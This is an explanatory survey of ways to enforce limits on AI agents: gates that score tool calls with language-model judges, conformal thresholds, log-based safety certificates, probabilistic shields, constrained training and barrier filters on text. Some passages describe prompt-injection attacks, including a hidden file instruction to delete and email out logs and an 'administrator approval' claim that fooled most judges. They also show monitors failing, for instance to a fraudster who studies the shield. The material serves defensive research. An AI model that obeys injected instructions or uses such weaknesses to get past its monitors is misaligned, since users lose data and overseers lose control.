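The proof encodes a computer program in a rule. Two such counters and a finite list of instructions can simulate any program, so for any program there is a rule that executes one of its instructions each time the agent performs a harmless action, "tick". The rule forbids the tick at which the program halts. It can therefore block an action only if the program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Enforcing the rule is still easy, because the gate executes only one instruction per tick.

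Caps, quotas and revocations avoid the problem. Ray shows that software can always answer the question when counters only go up, each comparison is with a fixed number, and the rule treats every recipient separately. If the cap is €500 and amounts are in whole euros, the checker can treat all totals above 500 alike, because the total never goes down. That leaves 502 cases, one for each total from 0 to 500 and one for everything above. The checker also needs to examine only one recipient, because any recipient's total that can exceed the cap can do so without the other recipients. A daily cap uses a new counter each day, with a trusted clock supplying the date. For revocation, the checker needs to track only one yes-or-no fact.

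The memory this check needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, but the running time may grow exponentially. Small additions can take a rule outside the class. Two examples are a budget in which refunds lower the total and a rule that the agent may not spend more on travel than on food, which compares two counters. A designer can stay within the class by not counting refunds, but this makes the budget tighter.

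### When a fallible judge has to decide

Whether an email contains personal data depends on its meaning, so the gate needs a *judge*, usually a language model, that gives each action a risk score. The gate blocks every action with a score of at least $\theta$. Lowering $\theta$ catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable actions.

For a simulated judge, Ray draws the scores of acceptable actions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and those of violations from one with mean 2.5, both with standard deviation 1. The trade-off is then:

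| Violations missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.25% | 62% |

The last row matters for longer tasks. If an agent takes 20 actions and any of them could be a violation, keeping the total risk below 5% allows a miss rate of only $0.05/20 = 0.25\%$ per action.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, gives the best possible trade-off for any fixed body of information. Ray uses it to show that no wrapper around the same information can do better. One experiment used 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call was instructed by the user and the other by untrusted text such as a web page. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance. When Ray also supplied the source of the instruction, a judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters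 made little use of the source, rating the unauthorised call as riskier in only 15 pairs and giving equal scores in the other 108.

A judge that works well on one type of violation may do badly on another. Llama Guard 3, a version of the classifier that Pandya and colleagues adapted for driving, caught 85% of the violations in a small hand-made set of tool calls. It caught only 54% of the attack instructions in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack an agent with hidden text. It blocked about a tenth of the acceptable items in each test.

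### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* uses known violations to choose a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate. Suppose we have the judge's scores for $n$ violations, and the next violation is *exchangeable* with them, meaning that all orderings of the $n+1$ cases are equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$. If $\theta$ is the $k$-th smallest of the known scores, the next violation scores below $\theta$ with a probability of at most $k/(n+1)$. For a target miss rate $\tau$, we therefore choose

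$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\tau \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 99 violations and a target of 5%, $k$ is 5. With 17 violations, $18 \times 0.05 = 0.9$ rounds down to zero, so no threshold qualifies and the gate has to block everything.

With all 23 judges that Ray tested on AgentDojo, the guarantee held only because the gate allowed nothing. The benchmark has 35 violations, and Ray calibrated on half of them at a time, which is fewer than the 19 or more that a 5% target needs. More examples would solve this particular problem, but the number needed rises quickly as the target gets stricter. The target of 0.25% per action in the 20-step task would need at least 399 known violations.

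A looser target of 10% gave a working threshold, but not a very useful one. With Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, as the judge, the gate missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable actions. With so few examples, the threshold was the lowest score any violation in the calibration half had received, so one harmless-looking violation could lower it.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give a higher miss rate. It also depends on future violations resembling the known ones, and an attacker can make them differ. Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the text that the judges saw. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, this clearly raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma's rose from 23% to 80%. Two Claude models from 2025 missed slightly fewer violations with the claim added, though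 chance could explain the difference.

If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ at any threshold, the bound on the risk of a task with $H$ steps rises from $\delta$ to $\delta + H\eta$. For 20 steps and a $\delta$ of 5%, an $\eta$ of one percentage point raises the bound to 25%. A designer can compensate with a stricter target of $\delta/H - \eta$ per step, but only if $\eta$ is below $\delta/H$, which is 0.25% here. Ray lists verifying such an $\eta$ for rewritten text as an open problem. The spending cap is unaffected because its counter does not take the attacker's text as input.

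### Blocking changes what the agent does next

These calculations treat the agent's proposals as fixed, but an agent may respond to a block by giving up or trying something else. Ray proves that this response matters, using an example of two agents that behave identically without a gate.

In a simple version, each agent's first action is a violation half the time, and the judge gives every action the same score. If the gate allows the first action, both agents follow it with a harmless one. If the gate blocks it, agent A's second action is still harmless, but agent B's is a violation half the time. To prevent every violation, the gate has to block both agents' first actions and B's second. It therefore blocks an average of 0.5 acceptable actions per task for A and 1 for B. The agents behave identically without a gate, so no amount of data from ungated runs would reveal this difference.

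To find the best gate, a designer therefore needs a model of how the agent responds to blocks. Ray worked through a two-step example with such a model and a 5% risk budget. A gate that used the earlier score blocked an average of 0.55 acceptable actions per task, compared with 1.14 for the best gate with a fixed threshold.

Ray then ran a small agent, Qwen2.5 7B, on AgentDojo's tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. Each condition covered 949 episodes, all with an attack in the environment:

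| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate clearly reduced successful attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the 560 office episodes, no attack succeeded with or without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The milder gate's overall reduction in successful attacks could be due to chance.

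In a second run of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. The proof does not depend on those 5, which Ray attributes to blocks that pushed the agent onto a different path. Random variation could also account for some or all of them, because the number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38 when Ray repeated the same episodes.

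The models in these reruns were small and are now old, so the rates give little idea of how a current agent would perform. An agent built on any model still needs to be tested with its gate switched on.

### What undecidability rules out

A broader objection comes from the theory of computation. *Rice's theorem* (1953) concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

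*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) makes a related argument about AI. Suppose a procedure could decide, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Take any harmless program $T$ and input $I$, and write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ and then harms people. The new program causes harm exactly when $T$ halts on $I$, so the procedure would also decide whether $T$ halts, which Turing showed is impossible in general. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, since it could run any program.

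The proof is correct, but it only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, so it may still be possible to prove things about a particular AI system. Real computers also have finite memory, which makes the halting question decidable in principle, but they have far too many possible states for this to help in practice.

A runtime check often avoids the need for prediction. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a program that must never overwrite the part of a disk from which the computer starts. No procedure can decide in advance, for every program, whether it will do so, but a monitor can stop the program when it is about to write there. This works because the forbidden action is easy to recognise and can always be stopped in time. "Harming people" is harder to enforce because it is not a specific action that can be put on a list for the monitor to check. And if the harm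 follows many steps after the decisive action, as with the car that is already too close to the wall, the monitor needs a model of the environment to determine when to intervene.

Another approach is to admit only systems that somebody has proved safe. Hamlen and colleagues illustrate the drawback with the requirement that a program must eventually halt. A checker could accept only programs that halt within 100 steps. It would never accept a program that runs forever, but it would also reject every program that halts after 101 steps or more. Schneider describes a less crude version called proof-carrying code, in which the supplier delivers a program with a proof that it obeys the rules, and the user's computer only has to check the proof.

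For the payment agent, this approach favours simple software. A short script that pays bills from an approved list could come with a proof that it never exceeds the cap. But it could not read an unusual invoice or question a supplier about it, which is why the user wanted a language model. The user can keep the model and require a proof only for the gate, but the guarantee then covers only the limits the gate can check.

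The designer can also let any agent run and block each action that nobody has proved safe. This is easy for a spending cap, because one addition proves that a payment fits the budget. For rules about meaning, the gate may have to block nearly everything, including steps that are dangerous to skip. Asking the user to approve the doubtful actions would avoid some of that damage. But if the gate flagged 78% of calls, as Ray's stricter gate did, the user would have to review most of the agent's work.

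## Safety bounds computed from an agent's logs

A gate can prove by addition that a payment fits a budget, but no equation describes how a web shop will respond to an order or how often a command will go wrong on a file system. Agents do, however, keep logs of the state, action and outcome at each step. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses such logs to bound the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm during a task of limited length. The bound holds for every policy behind the same shield, so a developer can replace the language model without recalculating the bound.

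### From a transcript to a finite model

A language model can base its next action on the whole transcript, which has no maximum length. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a few predicates that an engineer chooses, such as "the agent is in a protected directory" or "an irreversible call has executed". The state is the list of their truth values, so four predicates give at most 16 states. Each action is a type of tool call. If deleting a file is harmless in one folder and disastrous in another, either the action or the state has to record the folder.

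One action, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person. The shield permits HALT in every state. When the agent proposes a forbidden call, the system can either halt or ask for another proposal.

The analysis relies mainly on the *Markov property*, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier in the transcript.

### Estimating the probabilities

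Suppose the logs contain 5,000 uses of a command in a certain state, and it misfired 600 times. The estimated probability of a misfire is 12%, but the true one may be somewhat higher or lower. Baheri and Wei therefore surround each estimate with a confidence set. It contains every probability distribution within a distance $\beta$ of the estimate, where the distance is the sum of the differences over all outcomes. The radius is

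$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples for this state and action, $k$ is the number of possible outcomes, $R$ is the number of state-action pairs with more than one possible outcome, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that at least one of the sets excludes the true probabilities. With two outcomes, 200 pairs, $\delta = 0.05$ and 5,000 samples, the logarithm is $\ln 8000 \approx 8.99$ and $\beta \approx 0.06$. Raising one of two probabilities lowers the other by the same amount, so each can be off by half of $\beta$, or 0.03. The true misfire rate could be from 9% to 15%.

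The set is *distribution-free*, meaning that the formula requires no prior assumption about which probabilities are likely. Halving $\beta$ takes four times as many samples. The number of pairs matters much less, since raising it from 200 to 20,000 would increase $\beta$ only to 0.074. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) derives tighter inequalities for this distance, with the largest gains when there are many outcomes.

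An agent's earlier outcomes affect which actions it tries next and how often, which can bias estimates computed from its logs. For example, someone who flips a fair coin and stops as soon as heads are ahead will always report more heads than tails. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that standard sampling theory does not directly fit agents, because each step depends on what came before.

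Baheri and Wei solve this by fixing $n$ for each pair before looking at the logs and using only the first $n$ outcomes. If a pair has fewer than $n$, its confidence set contains every distribution over its possible outcomes, and the calculation uses the worst one. This rule lets them prove the formula without assuming that the samples are independent.

### The worst case over environments and policies

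The next step is *robust value iteration*. Let $\bar V_k(s)$ be an upper bound on the probability of harm within $k$ more steps from state $s$. It is always 1 in the failure set and 0 after HALT, and $\bar V_0$ is 0 in every other state. For those other states,

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\ \max_{q \in C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

where $D(s)$ contains the permitted actions and $C_{s,a}$ is the confidence set. The recursion thus assumes that the agent always takes the most dangerous permitted action, and that the environment has the most dangerous probabilities that the logs cannot rule out. The inner maximum is easy to compute: move up to $\beta/2$ of the probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones.

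Suppose a command destroyed a file in 1% of its 5,000 logged uses and otherwise left the state unchanged. With $\beta = 0.06$, the worst-case probability that it destroys a file is 4% per use. If the shield permits the command at every step of a ten-step task, the bound on the probability of losing a file is $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or 34%. To stay within a 5% risk budget, the shield can permit the command only once per task, which requires a predicate that records whether the agent has already used it.

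The bound covers every policy because no policy can do worse than the one in the recursion. Suppose a language model chooses randomly among the permitted actions, with odds that depend on the whole transcript. Its risk is a weighted average of the risks of those actions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. By the Markov property, using the transcript cannot make any of these actions more dangerous. Applying this argument backwards from the last step covers the whole task. The bound also covers a model hijacked by an attacker, as long as its actions still pass through the shield.

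### Choosing which actions to forbid

A shield that permits only HALT has a risk of zero, so some shield always meets the budget. To find a more useful one, Baheri and Wei's procedure starts by permitting every action. It then recalculates the bound with each action that the worst-case policy would take forbidden in turn. If forbidding one brings the bound within the budget, the procedure forbids it and stops. Otherwise it forbids the action that gives the largest reduction in risk relative to the usefulness lost, and repeats.

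The procedure penalises forbidding an action according to how often a policy pursuing the task would use it. If it only minimised the number of forbidden actions, it might confine the agent to its starting point instead of blocking access to the hazard. The procedure also keeps the goal reachable where possible. Baheri and Wei do not claim that the resulting shield is the least restrictive possible.

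The same logs can be used to choose the shield and compute the bound. The confidence sets describe the environment and do not depend on the shield, so if they all contain the true values, the bound is correct for every shield at once.

### Tests with known probabilities

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells with a 3-by-3 hazard in the middle. The agent had 16 steps to reach the opposite corner, and each move had a 16% chance of slipping. Because they had programmed the grid, they could calculate the true worst-case risk and compare it with the bound. Without a shield, the worst policy entered the hazard almost every time.

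A new shield was built from each of 200 independently drawn datasets, 100 with 2,500 episodes and 100 with 12,000. The true worst-case risk stayed within both the bound and the 10% risk budget for all 200. The average bound was 7.4% for the larger datasets, while the average true risk was only 0.8%.

This caution makes the shield more restrictive. One shield built from 12,000 episodes forbade half of the state-action pairs, but would have forbidden only a quarter if the method could have used every sample instead of the first $n$.

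### A hazard that never appears in the logs

The second test used a simulated file system. The agent had to get confirmation and then change a file on a live system. It could cause harm by gaining write permission there before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting a file elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a careful scripted agent that never did either.

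Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and tested each against an adversary that tried to cause harm:

| Shield | Certified risk | Adversary's success rate | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | No bound | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
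| Baheri and Wei's method | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The first shield failed because it gave a probability of zero to any disaster missing from the logs, and a careful agent's logs contain no disasters. Baheri and Wei's method treats every listed outcome of an untried action as possible, and blocks the action if any of those outcomes could lead to harm. The logs therefore need to cover normal work but not accidents.

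### Seven policies and no unsafe outcomes

Baheri and Wei then put seven policies behind the same shield without recalculating anything. One was the scripted agent, and the other six came from three Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each run with and without randomness in its answers. Each policy ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the live system's logs and email them out.

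None of the 1,050 episodes run with the shield was unsafe, compared with 0% to 84.7% of unshielded episodes, depending on the policy. Unshielded and with randomness turned off, the 7-billion-parameter model followed the attacker's instructions in 31 of 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked the deletion each time, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%.

For the 3-billion-parameter model run without randomness, the shield raised the success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. This model tended to change permissions before obtaining confirmation. When the shield blocked that call and the system prompted the model again, the model obtained the confirmation. The smallest model, also run without randomness, kept proposing the forbidden call until the system halted, so it was safe but never finished the task.

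If the episodes are independent, zero failures in 1,050 puts the average unsafe rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence. For any single policy, zero failures in 150 episodes shows only that the rate is below 2%, with the same confidence. If the true rate were 0.1%, 1,050 episodes would still pass without harm about 35% of the time, but an agent would cause harm about ten times in 10,000 such tasks. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when harm is rare, proving that its probability is above zero takes an extremely large sample.

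The experiment is good evidence that the shield works with policies other than those that produced the logs. It is much weaker evidence that the shield works on real file systems, because Baheri and Wei wrote the sandbox and knew which facts mattered in it. The experiment would not have revealed a predicate missing from their list or an outcome they had not thought of.

### What has to be true

The Markov property fails if the predicates leave out something that affects what happens next. Suppose a transfer is more likely to go to the wrong account when the agent copied the account number from an email, but no predicate records where the number came from. The risk estimated from the logs is then an average over all sources, and the risk for an agent that always copies from emails can be higher.

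Baheri and Wei test whether the predicates are too coarse by checking whether the outcomes of an action depend on the previous state. For example, the predicates are too coarse if a command fails 10% of the time after one previous state and 40% after another. They found no such dependence in the sandbox, where 15 state-action pairs had enough data to test. When they removed the confirmation predicate, they found dependence in 4 of the 7 testable pairs.

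One clear dependence refutes a set of predicates, but finding none does not certify it. The test covers only actions that appear often enough in the logs, and it checks only one step back, so it could miss an influence from five steps earlier. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, no pair on the grid had enough data to test.

A designer can allow for a small violation. If the past can shift an action's outcome probabilities by a distance of at most $\eta$, the bound for $T$ steps rises by at most $T\eta/2$. For a ten-step task, an $\eta$ of 0.01 could raise the bound by 0.05, which would use up a risk budget of 5%. The sandbox data cannot confirm a value that small, because the largest measured difference could reach about 0.20 by chance. If the test leads a designer to add predicates, the designer should compute the bound from new logs, because the proof does not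 cover predicates chosen to fit the same data.

The engineer also has to list every possible outcome of each action. Listing too many only loosens the bound, but leaving one out can invalidate it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) points out that no number of samples proves that an unseen outcome is impossible. A common workaround is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, the chance of missing a given outcome in 1,000 samples is at most about 0.004%. But the rare disasters that matter most may well be less likely than any minimum an engineer would choose.

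HALT must be safe in every state outside the failure set. A file system usually stays as it is when the agent stops, but the payment agent's subscriptions keep renewing, and a partly migrated website stays offline.

Finally, the environment must respond in the same way whichever policy acts. This assumption is reasonable for a file system, but it can fail when a fraudster studies the shield and sends invoices that exploit it. The probabilities of the environment's responses must also stay the same over time. The bound still holds if the language model is replaced, but a software update that changes what a command does can invalidate it.

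The method also treats every predicate as exactly known. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, study predicates supplied by a fallible classifier. In their example, one message has a 45% chance of containing confidential information and another has a 25% chance. A gate that applies a 50% threshold to each message would let the agent send both to an outside service. The chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper bound that holds for any correlation between the predicates, but they assume that an attacker cannot make the classifier fail more often.

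### Predicting what one particular agent will do

*Probabilistic model checking* is an older way to compute such risks. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as calculating the probability that a system with random behaviour reaches an unsafe state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a model of one agent's behaviour learned from its logs. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

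Suppose the logs show that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on turns it off 80% of the time and walks out 20% of the time. Once outside, it returns in time 70% of the time. If $x$ is the risk in the kitchen and $y$ the risk outside, then $x = 0.2y$ and $y = 0.3 + 0.7x$, so the risk is about 7% in the kitchen and 35% outside. A monitor that intervenes when the risk exceeds 10% would act as soon as the robot walked out, well before the ten minutes were up.

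Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o mini. Without monitoring, 41% of runs were unsafe and 59% completed the task. Stopping the agent whenever the predicted risk exceeded 10% cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but only 10% of runs completed the task. When the monitor instead warned the agent and let it reconsider, 14% of runs were unsafe and 48% completed the task.

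These figures measure how useful the monitor was and are not guarantees. Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs, but they calculated that estimating the risk to within ten percentage points would take 185 to about 100,000 runs, depending on the task and the type of guarantee. The learned model also combines the agent's choices with the environment's responses, so a new language model would need new logs. Baheri and Wei avoid this by estimating only how the environment responds.

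When the environment's probabilities are known, a model checker can compute an exact answer for one policy. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does this by querying the language model for its action in every reachable state. The method requires a policy that depends only on the current state, but most agents also use the transcript.

### Dividing a risk budget between possible futures

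Some shields apply their risk limit separately at each step, so small risks can add up. If an agent may take a 5% risk at each of ten steps, its total risk can reach about 40%. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a shield from a fixed dataset, with a confidence interval around each probability. The calculation leaves out risks the agent has already taken, which keeps it manageable. Baheri and Wei's bound covers the whole task.

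Even a shield that tracks total risk has to block some safe policies. Suppose the payment agent's risk budget is 1%. The next invoice is equally likely to come from supplier A or supplier B, and paying either without a check carries a 2% risk of fraud. An agent that skips the check for only one supplier has a total risk of 1%, while an agent that skips it for both has a total risk of 2%. When an invoice from A arrives and the agent proposes to pay it unchecked, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done with one from B. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of this kind to prove that no shield can always both keep every policy within such a budget and leave every safe policy unchanged.

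Hamel-De le Court and colleagues nevertheless prove that their shield admits every safe policy. The two results are compatible because their shield also requires the agent to state, at each step, how it divides its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. In the example, the agent could assign 2% to invoices from A and nothing to those from B, and the shield would enforce that division.

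This shield also accounts for errors in the estimated probabilities, but it needs a simulator that can generate samples for every state and action. Its confidence intervals are better suited to rare events. If a harmful outcome never occurs in 5,000 samples, this type of interval puts its probability at no more than about 0.2% in the setting of the earlier example, compared with 3% under Baheri and Wei's formula. In tests on three simulated environments, including a version of Pacman, the shield met its safety threshold whenever there was enough data to build it. A shield that treated the estimates as exact often missed the threshold with small or moderate samples.

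Heck and colleagues build shields from log files. They start by permitting only the safest actions, then add logged choices one at a time, keeping each only if the worst-case risk stays within the budget. The order matters because a risky choice that is of little use can take up budget that a more useful one needs.

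## Limits built into the model by training and steering

A shield controls which actions take effect but leaves the model that proposes them unchanged, so the model may keep proposing forbidden ones. Developers can also train the model to respect a limit, or they can correct its internal computations while it writes. Both methods can address limits that depend on meaning, such as "write nothing harmful", which no counter can track.

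### Training with a cost limit

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a reinforcement-learning problem with a second score. At each step $t$ the agent receives a reward $r_t$ and incurs a cost $c_t$, which might be 1 when it destroys the last copy of a file and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$ is the expected total reward, $J_C(\pi)$ is the same sum for the costs, and $d$ is the limit. The general form allows several costs, each with its own limit. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies this form to text. A cost can also penalise side effects, such as changes to files unrelated to the task.

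The usual method turns the limit into a price. It forms the *Lagrangian*

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

and alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier $\lambda$ and updating the multiplier with a step size $\mu$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \mu\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\}$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which one network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, the penalty weight $\lambda$ on unsafe behaviour increases.

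Suppose a shortcut raises an episode's reward by 1 but causes harm, at a cost of 1, in 5% of cases, and the limit on expected cost is $d = 0.01$. The shortcut is worth $1 - 0.05\lambda$ to the agent. When $\lambda$ is below 20, the best policy always takes the shortcut, so the expected cost is 0.05, which is over the limit, and $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ is above 20, the best policy never takes it, and $\lambda$ falls. The multiplier therefore ends up near 20, the penalty a designer would otherwise have had to guess.

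The best permitted policy takes the shortcut in 20% of episodes, but the updates in this example keep jumping between always taking it and never taking it. Only the average over many rounds comes close to 20%, but the developer releases the policy from the last round. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents a modified update whose final policy provably converges.

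Some methods also cap the multiplier, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in a test on a language model with 70 million parameters. A cap that is too low keeps the method from enforcing the limit. If $\lambda$ could not exceed 10 in the example, the agent would take the shortcut every time, at five times the permitted cost.

Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, made this kind of training practical for neural networks. Each update must keep the policy close to the previous one and satisfy an approximation of the cost limit, so the policy stays roughly within the limit during training as well as afterwards.

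Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues (2023), applies a cost limit to chatbots. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that a *reward model*, trained on people's preferences, scores highly. If one score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a harmful answer can still score highly by being very helpful. Safe RLHF therefore trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. It then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model.

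For this problem the best policy has a simple form. With the multiplier fixed, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this result to apply the limit while the model is running, since only the single number $\lambda$ remains to be found. The formula also shows that training of this kind makes harmful answers rarer without excluding them. With $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$, an extra cost of 1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%.

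### What an average hides

If an agent causes a harm of cost 1 in 1% of episodes, its average cost is 0.01, so it satisfies the limit $d = 0.01$. In a million episodes it causes the harm about 10,000 times.

The average can also hide which prompts get harmful answers. A chatbot that always gives a harmful answer to a particular 1% of prompts, and never to any others, meets the same limit. Anyone who finds those prompts can get a harmful answer every time.

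Discounting creates another gap. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 at step 500 counts as only $0.99^{500}$, or 0.0066. An agent certain to delete the user's last backup at step 500 would still satisfy the limit $d = 0.01$. Designers can avoid this in tasks of limited length by leaving out the discount.

One alternative is to limit the average over the worst cases, called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximises the average reward over the worst share $\alpha$ of answers. For costs, the same idea limits the average over the share $\alpha$ of answers with the highest costs.

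Consider two payment agents. Agent A loses €100 in one task out of 100, and agent B loses €10,000 in one task out of 10,000:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss over all tasks | €1 | €1 |
| Average over the worst 1% of tasks | €100 | €100 |
| Average over the worst 0.1% of tasks | €100 | €1,000 |
| Largest possible loss | €100 | €10,000 |

Neither the average nor the tail measure at 1% distinguishes the agents. The tail measure at 0.1% does, but training then needs enough data to estimate it. A batch of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of containing any of agent B's losses.

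Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of cost. Ideally, for every cost level, the new model would be no more likely than a reference model to exceed it. This is hard to train for directly, so their method, RAD, uses the requirement

$$\int_0^1 \max\{\,Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q),\ 0\,\}\,dq \ \ge\ \Delta$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of answers does not exceed and $\Delta$ is the required improvement. In their tests, RAD's answers were less harmful than those of Safe RLHF and about as helpful. The advantage in harmlessness carried over to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that differ from the training data.

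However, this formula adds up the improvements and ignores deterioration. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 1, while 99% of the new model's answers have a cost of 0 and the rest have a cost of 100. The left-hand side is 0.99, so the new model passes any requirement up to that value, even though its worst answers have 100 times the reference model's cost. Chittepu and colleagues also propose giving more weight to the highest costs, and this model would fail if all the weight were on the worst 1%.

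A worst-case limit would forbid every answer worse than a given threshold. Training alone cannot enforce such a limit on an ordinary language model. The model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which gives every token a probability above zero. If the system samples from all of them, every text up to the maximum length is possible, including the worst one. Excluding that text requires a mechanism that sets its probability to exactly zero, even if the probability is already tiny.

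These training limits also apply only on average over prompts like those in the training data. Perrier points out that a guarantee about a model's outputs must cover both the randomness of sampling and the errors training leaves in the parameters. The results above were measured on test prompts and do not bound either source of error for new prompts.

### A barrier function over text

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, do set probabilities to zero. They treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A classifier supplies the barrier function $h$, and the filter removes every token $t$ that violates the discrete barrier condition

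$$h(x \oplus t) \ge \rho\,h(x)$$

where $x \oplus t$ is the text $x$ with $t$ added. The system then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 and samples from them. With $\rho = 0$, this is a plain blocklist that removes only tokens that would make $h$ negative. With $\rho = 0.7$ and a current score of 0.6, it removes every token that would take the score below 0.42.

In the experiments, the aim was to keep text positive in tone. The classifier was a small language model trained to label text as negative, neutral or positive, and $h$ was its score for "positive" minus the higher of the other two. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, continued the sentence "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but" 100 times. The plain blocklist removed an average of 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 for $\rho = 0.2$ and 162 for $\rho = 0.7$. The stricter conditions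 probably removed fewer tokens because they keep the text further from the edge, so fewer continuations would cross it.

A second experiment gave less support to this advantage. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, used the first five tokens of 50 Reddit comments, chosen because the unfiltered model had continued them in a non-positive way. A separate language model, GPT-5-mini, rated the finished texts from 0 to 1:

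| Filter | Tokens removed per text | Positive tone | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| $\rho = 0$ (plain blocklist) | 368 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| $\rho = 0.2$ | 299 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| $\rho = 0.4$ | 469 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| $\rho = 0.6$ | 335 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| $\rho = 0.8$ | 575 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| $\rho = 1$ | 10,500 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

The filter can control its classifier's score much more reliably than the tone the score is supposed to measure. It is designed to keep that score positive at every step, yet most versions scored below 0.4 for positive tone with the separate judge. Between $\rho = 0$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the barrier condition made little difference to the tone compared with the blocklist. Only the strictest setting, which never lets the classifier's score fall, clearly improved the tone, and one of the resulting texts ended in a string of hashtags such as "#lovely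 #fun #easter".

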